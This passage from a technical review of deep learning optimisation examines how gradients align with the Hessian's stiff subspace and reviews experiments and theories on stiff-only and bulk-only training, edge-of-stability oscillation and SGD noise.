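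Marjankowska and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.0523 between the leading eigenvectors of separate untrained networks, which is roughly consistent with this. If signs are ignored, unrelated directions among all 89,610 parameters would have an average cosine of about 0.003, while directions that share an average input and differ only across 100 outputs would have one of about 0.08. The comparison is loose because the eigenvectors cover every layer and the 0.08 estimate covers only the first.

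A high start-to-end overlap is therefore stronger evidence of memory of the initial state at k = C − 1 than at k = m. *Dissecting Hessian* measured how much structure separately trained networks share, but it did not compare each network with its own initial state, so its results do not show how much a run retains from its start.

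## Experiments that restrict training to stiff or flat directions

Most of the gradient lies in a small, persistent subspace, which suggests that learning happens there. The most direct test of this is to remove either the stiff or the bulk component from every update and see whether the loss still falls.

### What the first-order argument predicts

According to the first-order argument of Gur-Ari and colleagues, the alignment equals the fraction of the full drop in loss that a step achieves when it keeps only the stiff component of the gradient. Their MNIST network had reached an alignment of 0.93 by step 50, so a stiff-only step at that point should achieve 93% of the drop, and a bulk-only step the remaining 7%.

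An experiment from five months earlier had suggested the opposite, though it tested only the stiffest eigenvector. In *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018) trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with SGD for four epochs, then followed only the gradient's component along the top eigenvector. The network moved to a flatter region, but its loss rose. When they instead removed that component from the updates, the network reached a sharper region with about the same loss as under ordinary SGD.

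### Stiff-only training stalls and bulk-only training keeps pace

Song and colleagues ran the test on the whole stiff subspace. They first trained with ordinary SGD, using mini-batches of 50 and square loss, until a moving average of the unsquared alignment passed 0.95 (about 0.90 when squared). After that, they recomputed the top k eigenvectors at every step and projected each mini-batch gradient onto either the stiff subspace or the bulk. A projection fixed at that point could fail simply because it had gone out of date.

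| Network | Data | k | Step size | Training accuracy at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three layers | 5,000 MNIST images | 10 | 0.01 | not given |
| Convolutional, three layers | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 0.001 | about 53% |
| Transformer, two layers | 1,000 film-review sentences (SST-2) | 2 | 0.001 | about 69% |

The first-order argument predicts that stiff-only training would be about 10% slower than ordinary training, and bulk-only training about ten times slower. In all three networks, stiff-only training instead stopped reducing the loss, which rose slowly over long runs. Bulk-only training lowered the loss as effectively as ordinary SGD, although it discarded most of each update.

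The networks' training accuracies at the switch were only 53% and 69%, so the results cannot be explained by the networks having little left to learn. The distance the weights moved after the switch is consistent with the loss curves. It grew at a similar rate under ordinary and bulk-only training, but stayed small and levelled off under stiff-only training, where steps mostly undo recent displacements caused by mini-batch noise.

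Stiff-only training also stalled with cross-entropy loss and in two standard image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet8. Those checks did not include bulk-only runs, so they don't show whether training can succeed without the stiff component in these settings. In a preliminary run on the full MNIST dataset, test accuracy followed the same pattern as training loss. It rose similarly under bulk-only training and SGD, but did not rise under stiff-only training.

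Song and colleagues then repeated the test with other optimisers:

- **Full-batch gradient descent at the edge of stability.** With η = 0.1 on the MNIST network, the gradient was strongly aligned with the stiff subspace. Stiff-only training stalled after a switch at step 2,500, and bulk-only training kept pace.
- **Sharpness-aware minimisation.** This method computes each gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current parameters, in order to find flatter regions. The outcome was the same after a switch at step 5,000.
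- **SGD with momentum, and Adam.** Their updates were less aligned with the stiff subspace: the unsquared ratio was between 0.5 and 0.8 for momentum and between 0.05 and 0.5 for Adam. Stiff-only versions of both stalled.

### Effective step sizes

The lower alignment of momentum and Adam suggests that these optimisers already take larger steps in the bulk. To measure this, Song and colleagues defined an effective step size for each subspace. For the bulk it is

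η_bulk = (θₜ − θₜ₊₁)·g_bulk / ‖g_bulk‖²

and the stiff version replaces g_bulk with g_top. In the earlier bowl with one stiff and one soft direction, suppose the gradient is (20, 1) and the optimiser moves the parameters by (−0.2, −0.1). The effective step size is 0.2 × 20/20² = 0.01 in the stiff direction and 0.1 × 1/1² = 0.1 in the soft one. For plain gradient descent, both always equal η.

The table gives averages over the first 1,000 steps of full-batch training, with a momentum parameter of 0.9.

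| Optimiser | Transformer: stiff | Transformer: bulk | MNIST network: stiff | MNIST network: bulk | CIFAR-10 network: stiff | CIFAR-10 network: bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.007 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.0010 | 0.0101 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.033 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.019 | 0.029 |
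| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.66 | 0.036 | 0.73 | 0.005 | 0.080 |

Momentum made the effective step size in the bulk 8 to 10 times that of plain gradient descent. This is close to the expected factor for a momentum coefficient of 0.9, since the decaying sum of past gradients approaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the current gradient if the gradient stays constant. In a stiff direction, the gradient often changes sign, so the terms of the sum partly cancel.

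Adam's per-parameter scaling is less selective, so much of the selectivity comes from momentum. Without momentum, the scaling enlarged the bulk steps 14 times as much as the stiff ones in the transformer, but only 1.2 and 1.5 times as much in the other two networks.

Song and colleagues compared four optimisers and found that those with a larger effective step size in the bulk trained faster in all three networks. This is a correlation, and Adam also changes the direction of the update within the bulk, which the effective step size does not capture. Experiments that directly scale the bulk component of the update give stronger evidence.

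### Bulk-only training becomes unstable at large step sizes

If the stiff directions limit the step size but contribute little to learning, removing them from the updates should allow larger steps. On a fixed quadratic loss, bulk-only updates never move the stiff coordinates, so the largest remaining curvature, λₖ₊₁, sets the stability limit instead of the sharpness. In the bowl with curvatures 20 and 1, this raises the largest stable step size from 0.1 to 2.

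In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) trained an MNIST network with SGD for 6,000 steps, then switched to bulk-only updates with a larger step size. The loss initially fell faster than it did under SGD with the same larger step size, but training later became unstable.

The advantage does not last because the curvature of a real network changes. Under SGD, the largest eigenvalues rose and then levelled off. Under bulk-only training they kept rising, and the growth was not confined to the directions that Zakarin and Singh had removed. With k = 20, the 21st eigenvalue also grew, and on a quadratic this is the eigenvalue that limits the step size for bulk-only training. The gradient norm also grew during training, whereas under SGD it usually shrinks. Part of this growth may come from the stiff directions. If bulk-only updates leave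 a displacement of 0.1 along a stiff direction while the curvature in that direction doubles from 20 to 40, that component of the gradient doubles from 2 to 4.

Song and colleagues had seen early signs of this problem. In their MNIST network, stiff-only SGD lowered the sharpness, while bulk-only SGD raised it faster than ordinary SGD did. At the edge of stability, bulk-only gradient descent pushed the sharpness past 2/η. The stiff component of the update therefore limits the sharpness, even though it barely lowers the loss.

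Zakarin and Singh also used bulk-only updates from the first step, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and recomputed the eigenvectors every ten steps. With small steps, the results were close to SGD's. A fully connected network with η = 0.01 reached a test accuracy of 37.6% to 39.6%, depending on k and on how many images they used to estimate the Hessian. SGD reached 39.7%. At η = 0.05 and 0.1, removing 20 directions gave accuracies between 18% and 36%, while SGD reached 39.7% and 40.8%. A convolutional network with η = 0.01 came within about two points of SGD's 54.8% when they removed 1, 10 or 20 directions, but reached only 35% to 38% when they removed five.

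When Zakarin and Singh switched an MNIST network to stiff-only updates at step 30, its loss kept falling until about step 50. Bulk-only training was slower than SGD during this period. Stiff directions therefore contribute to learning for the first few dozen steps, roughly while alignment is still forming. By the end of training, however, bulk-only runs from most switch points had reached a lower training loss than SGD, and the lowest losses came from switching within the first 30 steps.

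### Scaling the two components separately

A compromise is to shrink the stiff component and enlarge the bulk component. In 2018, Jastrzębski and colleagues reduced the step size along the stiffest directions. In most cases the network trained faster than with SGD at the same small step size, ended in a sharper region, and generalised equally well or better.

*BSFA* scales the two parts of each update separately, multiplying the stiff part by α and the bulk part by γ. In a two-layer transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on film reviews, the scaling began at step 4,000. Varying α between 0.1 and 3 had little effect on overall training speed, but larger values caused more frequent and larger spikes in the loss. Setting γ = 3 with α = 1 sped up training considerably. Setting both to 3, which is the same as tripling the step size, made training diverge.

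The same method also sped up the training of larger image classifiers by SGD with momentum. With α = 0.5 and γ = 4, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 needed 50 epochs to match the test accuracy that tuned training without the scaling reached in 200. This fourfold speed-up equals the factor by which *BSFA* enlarged the bulk steps, as expected if those steps determine how fast training progresses. The speed-up is measured in epochs rather than computing time, and Lanczos iteration adds considerable computation to each epoch.

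One version of *BSFA* saves computation by not using the Hessian. It keeps a short list of recent updates and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which they vary most. These should be the stiff directions, because updates swing back and forth in stiff directions and change little from step to step in the bulk. In the small transformer, the subspace from PCA almost coincided with the one from Lanczos iteration. Applied separately to each block of parameters, this version roughly halved the training needed for language models with 72 and 134 million parameters, compared with the widely used optimiser AdamW. The speed-up is less direct evidence about the Hessian's own eigenvectors, because this version estimates the subspace from updates.

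Faster training does not always improve generalisation. Zakarin and Singh trained networks on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of the two scales. Larger bulk steps consistently went with lower training loss, but the highest test accuracies came from settings that gave relatively more weight to the stiff component, although some settings that favoured the bulk were also competitive. The two *BSFA* image classifiers, trained with relatively more weight on the bulk, lost no test accuracy. How the balance affects generalisation remains unclear because the experiments differ in network size, amount of data and momentum.

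### Choosing directions by their share of the gradient

The experiments so far define a subspace by its curvature. AliAhmad and Shukla (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, instead rank all the Hessian's eigenvectors by their share of the gradient's squared length,

aᵢ = (vᵢ·g)² / ‖g‖²

and keep the smallest set whose shares add up to a threshold τ, such as 0.95. They recompute the set at every step, so its size and its mix of stiff and soft directions can change. Their test cases are physics-informed networks, which learn the solution of a differential equation by minimising the amount by which their output violates it.

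The result depended on how they chose the step size. For a wave equation and a network of 1,981 parameters, they first used a line search, which shortens each step until the loss falls sufficiently. With this method, restricted gradient descent ended with an error 6% to 21% higher than unrestricted training. Some of the selected eigenvectors had curvatures among the largest in the spectrum, and others had curvatures close to zero.

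With a fixed step size, the restricted run made little further progress after a spike in the loss near step 5,000. By then the gradient was oscillating along the stiffest direction, which accounted for at least 95% of its squared length, so the rule selected only that direction. In a smaller network of 921 parameters, restricted runs stalled for every threshold up to 0.9999. Only runs with thresholds of 0.99999 and above kept up with unrestricted training, and they used 400 to 700 of the 921 directions for most of training.

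These results show that training may depend on a very small part of the gradient. A threshold of 0.9999 discards at most a ten-thousandth of the gradient's squared length, yet the discarded part was essential. Under a line search, the stiff component did not dominate the rest, so a small set of directions could include the useful soft ones.

AliAhmad and Shukla also tested Gauss–Newton steps, which divide each component of the gradient by its curvature and so move much further in soft directions. On Poisson's equation with a line search, the restricted method typically used 10 to 16 of the 1,981 directions at a time. Its final errors were 0.8 to 2.3 millionths, compared with 0.4 to 1.8 millionths for the unrestricted method. But it took 1,300 to 2,580 steps to bring the training loss below 10⁻⁹, while the unrestricted method took 50 to 70. AliAhmad and Shukla ran each configuration only once,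 and finding the directions required a full matrix decomposition at every step.

### A walk through the bulk

Bulk-only training can work only if moving through the bulk can change what a network does. *Hessian Surgery* reports an experiment that seems to contradict this. Starting from a trained ResNet-50 with 23.6 million parameters, the experiment took 20 steps of length 0.1 in a random direction, after removing any component in the nine stiffest directions. The loss went from 0.5295 to 0.5293, overall accuracy went from 84.98% to 84.96%, and no class's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 percentage points. The paper concludes that the information that distinguishes classes is concentrated in those nine directions.

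Movement along the stiff eigenvectors had a much larger effect. *Hessian Surgery* moved the same network by at most 0.02 in each of eight rounds, along combinations of these eigenvectors chosen to help the weakest classes. Accuracy rose from 68.6% to 76.1% on cats and from 69.0% to 74.9% on dogs. Overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.7%, so the movement redistributed accuracy between classes without improving the total.

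But the walk compares chosen stiff directions with a random bulk direction, and a random direction in 23.6 million dimensions has almost no component along anything useful, or along the stiff directions. The eight clearly separated eigenvalues add up to about 2,306, so together they contribute on average 2,306/23.6 million ≈ 0.0001 to the curvature in a random direction. Over a distance of 2, this raises a quadratic loss by ½ × 2² × 0.0001 = 0.0002, so the walk would have looked much the same if the stiff directions had not been removed from the random one. The result shows that most directions are flat, but not that the bulk contains no useful ones.

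Gradients can find useful flat directions. In another experiment, *Hessian Surgery* fine-tuned the rebalanced network for 15 epochs using only the bulk component of the gradient. Overall accuracy rose from 84.7% to 85.1%, compared with 84.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. The gain is only 20 of 5,000 test images, but accuracy on individual classes changed by several points, with cats falling back to 71.0%. The experiment recomputed the stiff directions only once per epoch, so the updates may have included some movement along them.

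### The training Jacobian has a different bulk

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, found that training fails when restricted to a subspace they call the bulk. Song and colleagues use the same word for a different subspace, which is why their result looks like the opposite.

The training Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones. It describes how training transforms a small change in the starting point. Training amplifies a change along directions with singular values above 1 and shrinks it along those with values below 1. If the value is 1 and the direction is unchanged, the final parameters shift by the same amount and in the same direction as the initial ones.

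Belrose and Scherlis computed this Jacobian for a network with one hidden layer and 4,810 parameters, trained on small images of digits. About 3,000 of its singular values were extremely close to 1, and the corresponding directions form its bulk. They call the directions with larger singular values, roughly 500 of them, the chaotic region, and the 750 or so with smaller values the stable region. Moving the final weights along the bulk barely changed predictions for test images, though it did change predictions for random noise.

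They then retrained the network from the same starting point within fixed subspaces. Training in the Jacobian's bulk made no progress unless the subspace had around 4,000 dimensions, by which point it included many directions from outside the bulk. Training worked in 750 to 1,000 directions from the chaotic end of the spectrum and in 1,000 from the stable end, where about 300 may be enough.

On a quadratic loss, the Hessian's bulk can differ from the training Jacobian's bulk. After gradient flow for time t, the Jacobian has a singular value of e^(−λt) for a direction with curvature λ, so the value stays at 1 only if λ is zero. With a curvature of 0.001, it falls to 0.37 by t = 1,000. If the stiff curvatures are around 20, this direction is clearly in the Hessian's bulk but not in the Jacobian's.

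With ten classes, the Hessian's bulk has 4,800 of the network's 4,810 dimensions. About 1,810 dimensions lie outside the Jacobian's bulk, and removing the ten stiff directions leaves at least 1,800 of them. Song and colleagues' bulk-only training can use all of these, so it can succeed even though training in the Jacobian's bulk fails.

Belrose and Scherlis ran these restricted experiments only on their small network. For a convolutional network with 61,706 parameters, they found that most singular values were again close to 1, but they did not compute the corresponding directions.

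### Random subspaces and subspaces from the training path

Training can also succeed in a subspace chosen at random, without regard to the loss. To restrict training this way, one draws a random matrix P with d columns, writes the parameters as θ = θ₀ + Pz, and trains only the d numbers in z. The intrinsic dimension of the task is the smallest d at which the network performs nearly as well as it does when all its parameters are trained. Belrose and Scherlis, citing Li and co-workers, report intrinsic dimensions in the hundreds or low thousands for image classification on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

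Training in a random subspace can work because an overparameterised network has a high-dimensional set of good solutions. In three-dimensional space, a random plane almost always crosses a given line, but a random line almost always misses it. Similarly, a random d-dimensional subspace should reach a good solution once d plus the dimension of the solution set is at least the total number of parameters.

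This success is consistent with the failure of stiff-only training, which uses only about one direction per class. For a ten-class problem, a random subspace of 750 dimensions has 75 times as many dimensions as the stiff subspace, but it contains far less of the gradient. In the MNIST network of Gur-Ari and colleagues, which has 89,610 parameters, such a random subspace would contain on average 0.8% of the gradient's squared length, while the top ten eigenvectors contain 93%. The share of the gradient in a subspace is therefore a poor guide to whether training can succeed there.

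The number of dimensions alone does not determine whether training in a subspace succeeds. Song and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Li and co-workers, who trained ResNet8 on CIFAR-10 in only 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. Li's group recorded the parameters at many points during an ordinary run and used PCA to find a subspace that approximately contained the path. Because the subspace comes from a completed run, it already includes information about where training leads.

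Song and colleagues explain the difference with the loss ½(1000x² + y²). The stiff direction is the x-axis, but SGD soon settles near x = 0 and then travels along y. PCA of the parameters therefore gives a direction close to the y-axis. *BSFA* instead applies PCA to recent updates and recovers the stiff directions, because individual updates still vary most along x.

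## Why the gradient points into directions that barely lower the loss

The loss ½(1000x² + y²) also shows how the gradient can lie almost entirely in a stiff direction while most of the remaining loss lies in a flat one. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), so the flat direction y accounts for only 0.25% of the gradient's squared length. But y contributes 0.125 to the loss and x contributes 0.05, so about 71% of the remaining loss lies along y.

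On any quadratic with positive curvature, the loss remaining along an eigenvector vᵢ is (vᵢ·g)²/(2λᵢ). Alignment uses the squared gradient without dividing by the curvature, so it overweights x relative to y by a factor of a thousand as a measure of remaining loss.

A small displacement in a stiff direction is therefore enough to align the gradient closely with the stiff subspace. But with small steps and no noise, that displacement soon decays, and the gradient turns towards the flat directions. Song and colleagues identify two processes that sustain the displacement: sampling noise and, at large step sizes, oscillation at the edge of stability.

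### Sampling noise in a steep valley

Song and colleagues treated the quadratic as the average of two training examples, with losses L + 100xy and L − 100xy. Each step of SGD picks one of them at random. With η = 0.0001, a step gives

x → 0.9x ∓ 0.01y and y → 0.9999y ∓ 0.01x

The landscape is a valley whose floor runs along y. Each step moves x 10% of the way back to the floor but also shifts it by 0.01y in a random direction. At y = 0.5, these two effects balance at a typical distance of 0.0115 from the floor, so (0.01, 0.5) is a typical point on the path. The random shifts and the gradient along the valley both shrink in proportion to y, so the alignment stays at about 0.998 throughout the descent.

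The first-order argument leaves out the loss that the noise adds back. At y = 0.5, the stiff part of the gradient lowers the loss by 0.0125 per step on average, and the noise raises it by the same amount. The flat part lowers the loss by only 0.000025 per step, but almost none of that decrease is undone. Over many steps, all of the net progress is therefore along y.

The gradient can align with stiff directions even when the noise is no larger along them. Song and colleagues also ran full-batch descent on this quadratic with equal random noise in both coordinates, and the gradient again aligned with x. This happens because the same displacement produces a gradient 1,000 times larger along x than along y.

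In real networks, the noise seems to be larger along stiff directions. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* cites evidence from Zhang, Yang and Tu that the noise variance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ grows roughly as λ^γ, with γ between 1 and 2. In the paper's own experiments, four copies of a network started from the same parameters, and each trained for five steps on different mini-batches. The differences between each copy's parameters and the average of the four were then recorded. The span of a few dozen of these differences contained a substantial part of the gradient's stiff component. For a small transformer, three to twelve differences were enough to capture most of it.

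This scatter is evidence about the noise itself, because curvature pulls the copies back together at stable step sizes. If the noise had been equally strong in every direction, the copies would have scattered less in stiff directions than in flat ones.

### Switching the noise off and on

If sampling noise causes the alignment, removing the noise should make it disappear almost at once. In the quadratic example, full-batch descent from (0.01, 0.5) shrinks x by 10% per step. After 50 steps, the alignment has fallen from 0.9975 to about 0.01, while y has moved only from 0.5 to 0.4975.

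Song and colleagues saw the same thing in their MNIST network. After 20,000 steps of SGD, they switched to full-batch descent with the same step size of 0.01, and alignment quickly fell from near 1 to near 0. In another run, they switched from full-batch descent to SGD, and alignment quickly rose to near 1. The loss and the top eigenvalues changed much more smoothly in both cases.

The two methods also followed nearly the same path. When both started from the same parameters, the distance between them stayed far smaller than the distance either had travelled. So alignment can differ completely between two runs that learn almost the same thing.

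Two further experiments varied the amount of noise:

- **Batch size.** Mini-batches of 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 gave lower alignment as the batch grew, and the full batch of 5,000 gave none. The loss curves were similar throughout.
- **Injected noise.** Adding random Gaussian noise after each full-batch step brought the alignment back, and more noise gave higher alignment.

Based on the quadratic, alignment should fall slowly at first as batch size grows. Making the batch ten times larger divides the noise variance by about ten, which lowers the alignment only from 0.998 to 0.98. Dividing the variance by 1,000 lowers the alignment to about 0.34.

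### Oscillation at the edge of stability

Full-batch gradient descent has no sampling noise, yet its gradient also aligns with the stiff subspace when the step size η is large. In the MNIST network, Song and colleagues found that alignment jumped when the sharpness reached 2/η. The table compares the four combinations they tested on this network.

| Training | Step size | Alignment | What keeps the network off the valley floor |
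|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | 0.01 | near 0 | nothing |
| SGD | 0.01 | near 1 | sampling noise |
| Full batch | 0.1 | near 1 once sharpness reaches 2/η | oscillation |
| SGD | 0.1 | near 1 | both |

On a fixed quadratic, oscillation above the limit would grow forever. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why it stays bounded in a network. Let S be the sharpness, u its eigenvector, z the displacement along u, and q the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Their argument has four stages:

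1. **Sharpening.** Moving downhill on the loss also raises the sharpness. Each step increases q by ηa, where a = −∇L·∇S.
2. **Growth.** Once q is positive, z → −(1 + ηq)z, so the displacement changes sign at every step and grows.
3. **Correction.** The loss averaged over the two sides of the swing is about L + ½Sz². The gradient of the second term, ½z²∇S, pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness. The change in q per step becomes η(a − ½bz²), where b = ‖∇S‖², and it turns negative when |z| exceeds √(2a/b).
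4. **Return.** The sharpness falls below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks, and the cycle starts again.

The correction comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which are zero for a quadratic. The cycle can also settle, with |z| = √(2a/b) and the sharpness equal to 2/η.

Suppose η = 0.1, so the limit is 20. Away from u, the gradient has length 0.2, ∇S has length 10, and the angle between ∇S and the downhill direction is 60°. Then a = 0.2 × 10 × 0.5 = 1 and b = 100, so the displacement settles at about 0.14. The gradient along u has length 20 × 0.14 = 2.8 and accounts for at least 99.5% of the gradient's squared length. The first-order estimate of the drop in loss is 0.8 per step. But the gradient along u only flips sign at each step, and the rest of the gradient lowers the loss by 0.003.

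Damian and colleagues show that gradient descent stays close to the path of a constrained method, which lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The constraint blocks movement in only two directions, u and ∇S, so large steps still make fast progress in the others. They tested the theory on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer. It predicted the loss and sharpness accurately, although for some runs, especially with logistic loss, they had to use a more general version of the equations.

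The theory assumes that descent raises the sharpness but doesn't explain why. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that this has been proved only for reduced models. The theory also allows only one unstable eigenvalue. In a classifier, several of the top eigenvalues reach the limit one after another, and Damian and colleagues found that the motion then looked much more chaotic. *Edge Flow* (2026) presents a continuous-time model that reproduces the loss spikes and the oscillation of the sharpness.

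*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a simpler argument for why the curvature can't stay above the limit for long. If the average curvature along each step exceeds 2/η by at least δ, every step is at least 1 + ηδ times as long as the last. With η = 0.1 and δ = 1, steps would become nearly 14,000 times as long within 100 steps, which is impossible if the parameters stay in a bounded region. The argument doesn't show how the network gets back below the limit.

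With mini-batches, SGD can become unstable while the sharpness is still below 2/η. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) attributes this to variation in curvature between batches. If the curvature along u has mean λ and standard deviation s, a step multiplies the variance of the displacement by (1 − ηλ)² + η²s² on average. With η = 0.1 and s = 6, this factor reaches 1 at λ = 18 instead of 2/η = 20.

### Step sizes at which stiff-only updates raise the loss

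Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, developed the noisy valley into a theory of quadratic losses with any number of dimensions. Let κᵢ² be the variance of the gradient noise along vᵢ. One step of SGD changes the expected loss along vᵢ by

−η(vᵢ·g)² + ½ηλᵢ·η[(vᵢ·g)² + κᵢ²]

The first term is the gain that the first-order argument counts. The second is the cost of overshooting and noise. Summing over the stiff directions shows that a stiff-only step lowers the expected loss only if η is below

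η_stiff = 2Σ(vᵢ·g)² / Σλᵢ[(vᵢ·g)² + κᵢ²]

The limit for bulk-only steps, η_bulk, has the same form, with sums over the bulk directions.

At (0.01, 0.5) in the two-example valley, the noise variance is 2,500 along x and 1 along y. A stiff-only step therefore lowers the expected loss only if the step size is below η_stiff ≈ 0.000077, and a bulk-only step only if it is below η_bulk = 0.4. The step size of 0.0001 lies between these limits, so a stiff-only step raises the expected loss and a bulk-only step lowers it. η_stiff would exceed η_bulk only if more than 99.9999% of the squared gradient were stiff.

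Deng and colleagues use this range to explain why stiff-only training fails. It explains why the loss can rise at a single step, but on a fixed quadratic the loss can't keep rising. As x moves away from the floor, η_stiff grows, and at the typical distance of 0.0115 it equals the step size, so the loss stays level on average. Song and colleagues saw a slow rise over long runs, which needs a further explanation. They suggest that noise in the stiff directions pushes the network towards regions of lower sharpness.

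The same theory gives a critical step size for alignment. In expectation, a step multiplies the squared gradient in a group of directions by

Σ[(1 − ηλᵢ)²(vᵢ·g)² + η²λᵢ²κᵢ²] / Σ(vᵢ·g)²

Alignment rises when this factor is larger for the stiff directions than for the bulk. In the valley example, the bulk factor is about 1 at both step sizes. The stiff factor is 1.06 at η = 0.0001, so alignment rises, and 0.965 at η = 0.00005, so alignment falls. The critical step size is about 0.000077. It nearly matches η_stiff because, with a single stiff direction, the stiff loss and the stiff squared gradient grow together.

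At very high alignment, the bulk gradient is so small that noise will almost certainly enlarge it. The bulk factor then exceeds the dominant factor at every step size, so alignment falls. Deng and colleagues call this regime self-correcting. If λₖ is m times λₖ₊₁, the regime begins when alignment is within order 1/m² of perfect. With a large enough step size, alignment should rise when it is low, fall when it is very high, and stay around values in between.

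For a constant step size and a large initial displacement, they prove that alignment first falls and later settles at a high value. Their simulations used 500 dimensions, 50 of them stiff, with m from 5 to 500. All showed both phases, and the final alignment came closer to 1 as m grew. In Gur-Ari and colleagues' networks, alignment instead started low and soon rose. The theory assumes a clear gap between stiff and bulk directions from the start, which an untrained network may not yet have.

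### From 50 stiff directions in 500 to ten in 90,000

The formulas for η_stiff and η_bulk hold in any number of dimensions, so they should describe a single step in a network wherever a quadratic approximation is accurate. The results on alignment also assume a fixed Hessian with only positive curvatures, and they apply in the limit where the number of dimensions d goes to infinity while k/(d − k) stays constant. In that limit k, the dimension of the stiff subspace, grows in proportion to d. But in a classifier, k stays near the number of classes regardless of how many parameters the network has.

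We can test how much this matters with their formula for the final alignment. For small steps, each direction contributes in proportion to λᵢκᵢ². The table applies this to their simulated dimensions and to the MNIST network of Gur-Ari and colleagues, which has 89,610 parameters and ten stiff directions. It assumes one curvature for all the stiff directions and another for all the bulk directions.

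| Dimensions | Noise variance | Alignment at m = 100 | Alignment at m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 stiff of 500 | equal in all directions | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 10 stiff of 89,610 | equal in all directions | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 stiff of 89,610 | proportional to curvature | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| 10 stiff of 89,610 | proportional to curvature squared | 0.99 | above 0.999 |

With equal noise in every direction, the many bulk directions together contribute more to the gradient than the ten stiff ones. The theory can still produce the alignment measured in networks if the noise is larger in stiff directions, as the evidence suggests, or if most of the bulk is much flatter than in the table. A real run may also end before noise builds up fully in the bulk, which would make alignment higher than the formula predicts. This build-up takes roughly 1/(ηλ) steps in a direction of curvature λ, or 10,000 steps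 for η = 0.01 and λ = 0.01.

The condition under which alignment is guaranteed to rise transfers less well. Deng and colleagues prove it for alignments up to

1 / (1 + (s_max/s_min) · ((d − k)/k) · (λₖ₊₁/λₖ)²)

where s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest noise variances in any direction. With equal noise and m = 100, this threshold is 0.999 for their simulated dimensions but 0.53 for the MNIST network. The noise from 60,000 training images cannot span 89,610 dimensions either, so s_min is zero in that network and the threshold drops to zero. Alignment may still rise, but this theorem no longer guarantees it.

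A fixed quadratic also can't describe how the stiff directions change. Bulk-only training increases the curvature of real networks, and large steps can rotate the eigenvectors.

### Instability can rotate the stiff directions

Wang and Roberts (2024), in *Can Stability Be Detrimental?*, first studied this turning in a two-parameter model with loss (θ₁θ₂)². At (−0.1, 10), the stiffest eigenvector lies 1.15° from the θ₁ axis, and the largest stable step size is about 0.01. One step with η = 0.001 reduces the angle to 0.92°. One step with η = 0.013 overshoots the valley floor and leaves the eigenvector 1.83° from the axis, on the other side. Unstable steps turn the stiff direction away from the stiffest parameter, θ₁, while small stable steps turn it towards θ₁.

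They then followed a fully connected network on FashionMNIST through three periods of instability under full-batch training. In each period, the top eigenvectors gradually turned away from their starting directions. Cutting the step size to a fifth before the instability ended immediately reversed the rotation. When the instability ended without this cut, the individual eigenvectors stayed rotated, but the subspace spanned by the top three remained similar. Most of the lasting rotation was therefore within the stiff subspace, where it does not reduce the overlap.

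Small losses of overlap could still add up over many periods of instability. Each of the three periods had its own baseline, so we can't tell from them whether this happens over a whole run.

Wang and Roberts conjecture that rotation ends the instability by helping the network reach flatter regions. They question whether sharpening continues during instability, as Damian and colleagues assume, because they saw no clear sign of it in their experiments. But their two-parameter model predicts a smooth return to stability, while the return in real networks was abrupt, so rotation alone does not fully explain the return.

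### Outlier examples with opposing gradients

The theories above treat a stiff direction as an abstract axis. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, looked for the training examples that give rise to it. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and picked out the images whose loss rose or fell most in a single step. They sorted these images by eye into pairs of groups that share a prominent feature but have different labels. One pair was planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky.

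Early in training, blue sky is a useful clue that an image shows a plane. If the network relies more on this clue, the loss falls for planes but rises for birds and everything else in front of sky. The network soon reaches a point where the gradients from the two groups cancel. Their curvatures still add, so this direction is stiff.

In a simple case, half the sky images show planes and half show other objects, and one parameter w adds 10w to the score for "plane" on all of them. At w = 0, the gradient is −5 for planes and 5 for the other objects, so they cancel, and the curvature is 25. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.69, the lowest that w alone can achieve. Moving w to 0.1 lowers the loss on planes to 0.31 but raises it on the other objects to 1.31, so the average rises to 0.81. To get the average below 0.69, the network must learn another feature, such as the shape of a wing.

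In the experiments, the losses of paired groups alternated in growing swings, and the overall loss spiked when the swings became large enough. Rosenfeld and Risteski also passed a plain sky-coloured image through the network at each stage of training. The predicted probability of "plane" swung back and forth as expected. The network's internal response to the colour grew at first and then slowly declined. When they trained another image network, VGG-11, with steps too small to cause oscillation, its response to the colour kept growing.

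They conjecture that opposing groups directly cause the edge of stability, and prove a version of the effect for a two-layer linear network. The evidence from real networks is mostly correlational, and because the groups were sorted by eye, it is hard to say how much of the stiff subspace they explain. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) uses a more objective measure, the alignment of different subsets of the data with the top Hessian eigenvector. Applying this measure to the opposing groups could show how much each contributes to the unstable direction.

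### Is the alignment "spurious"?

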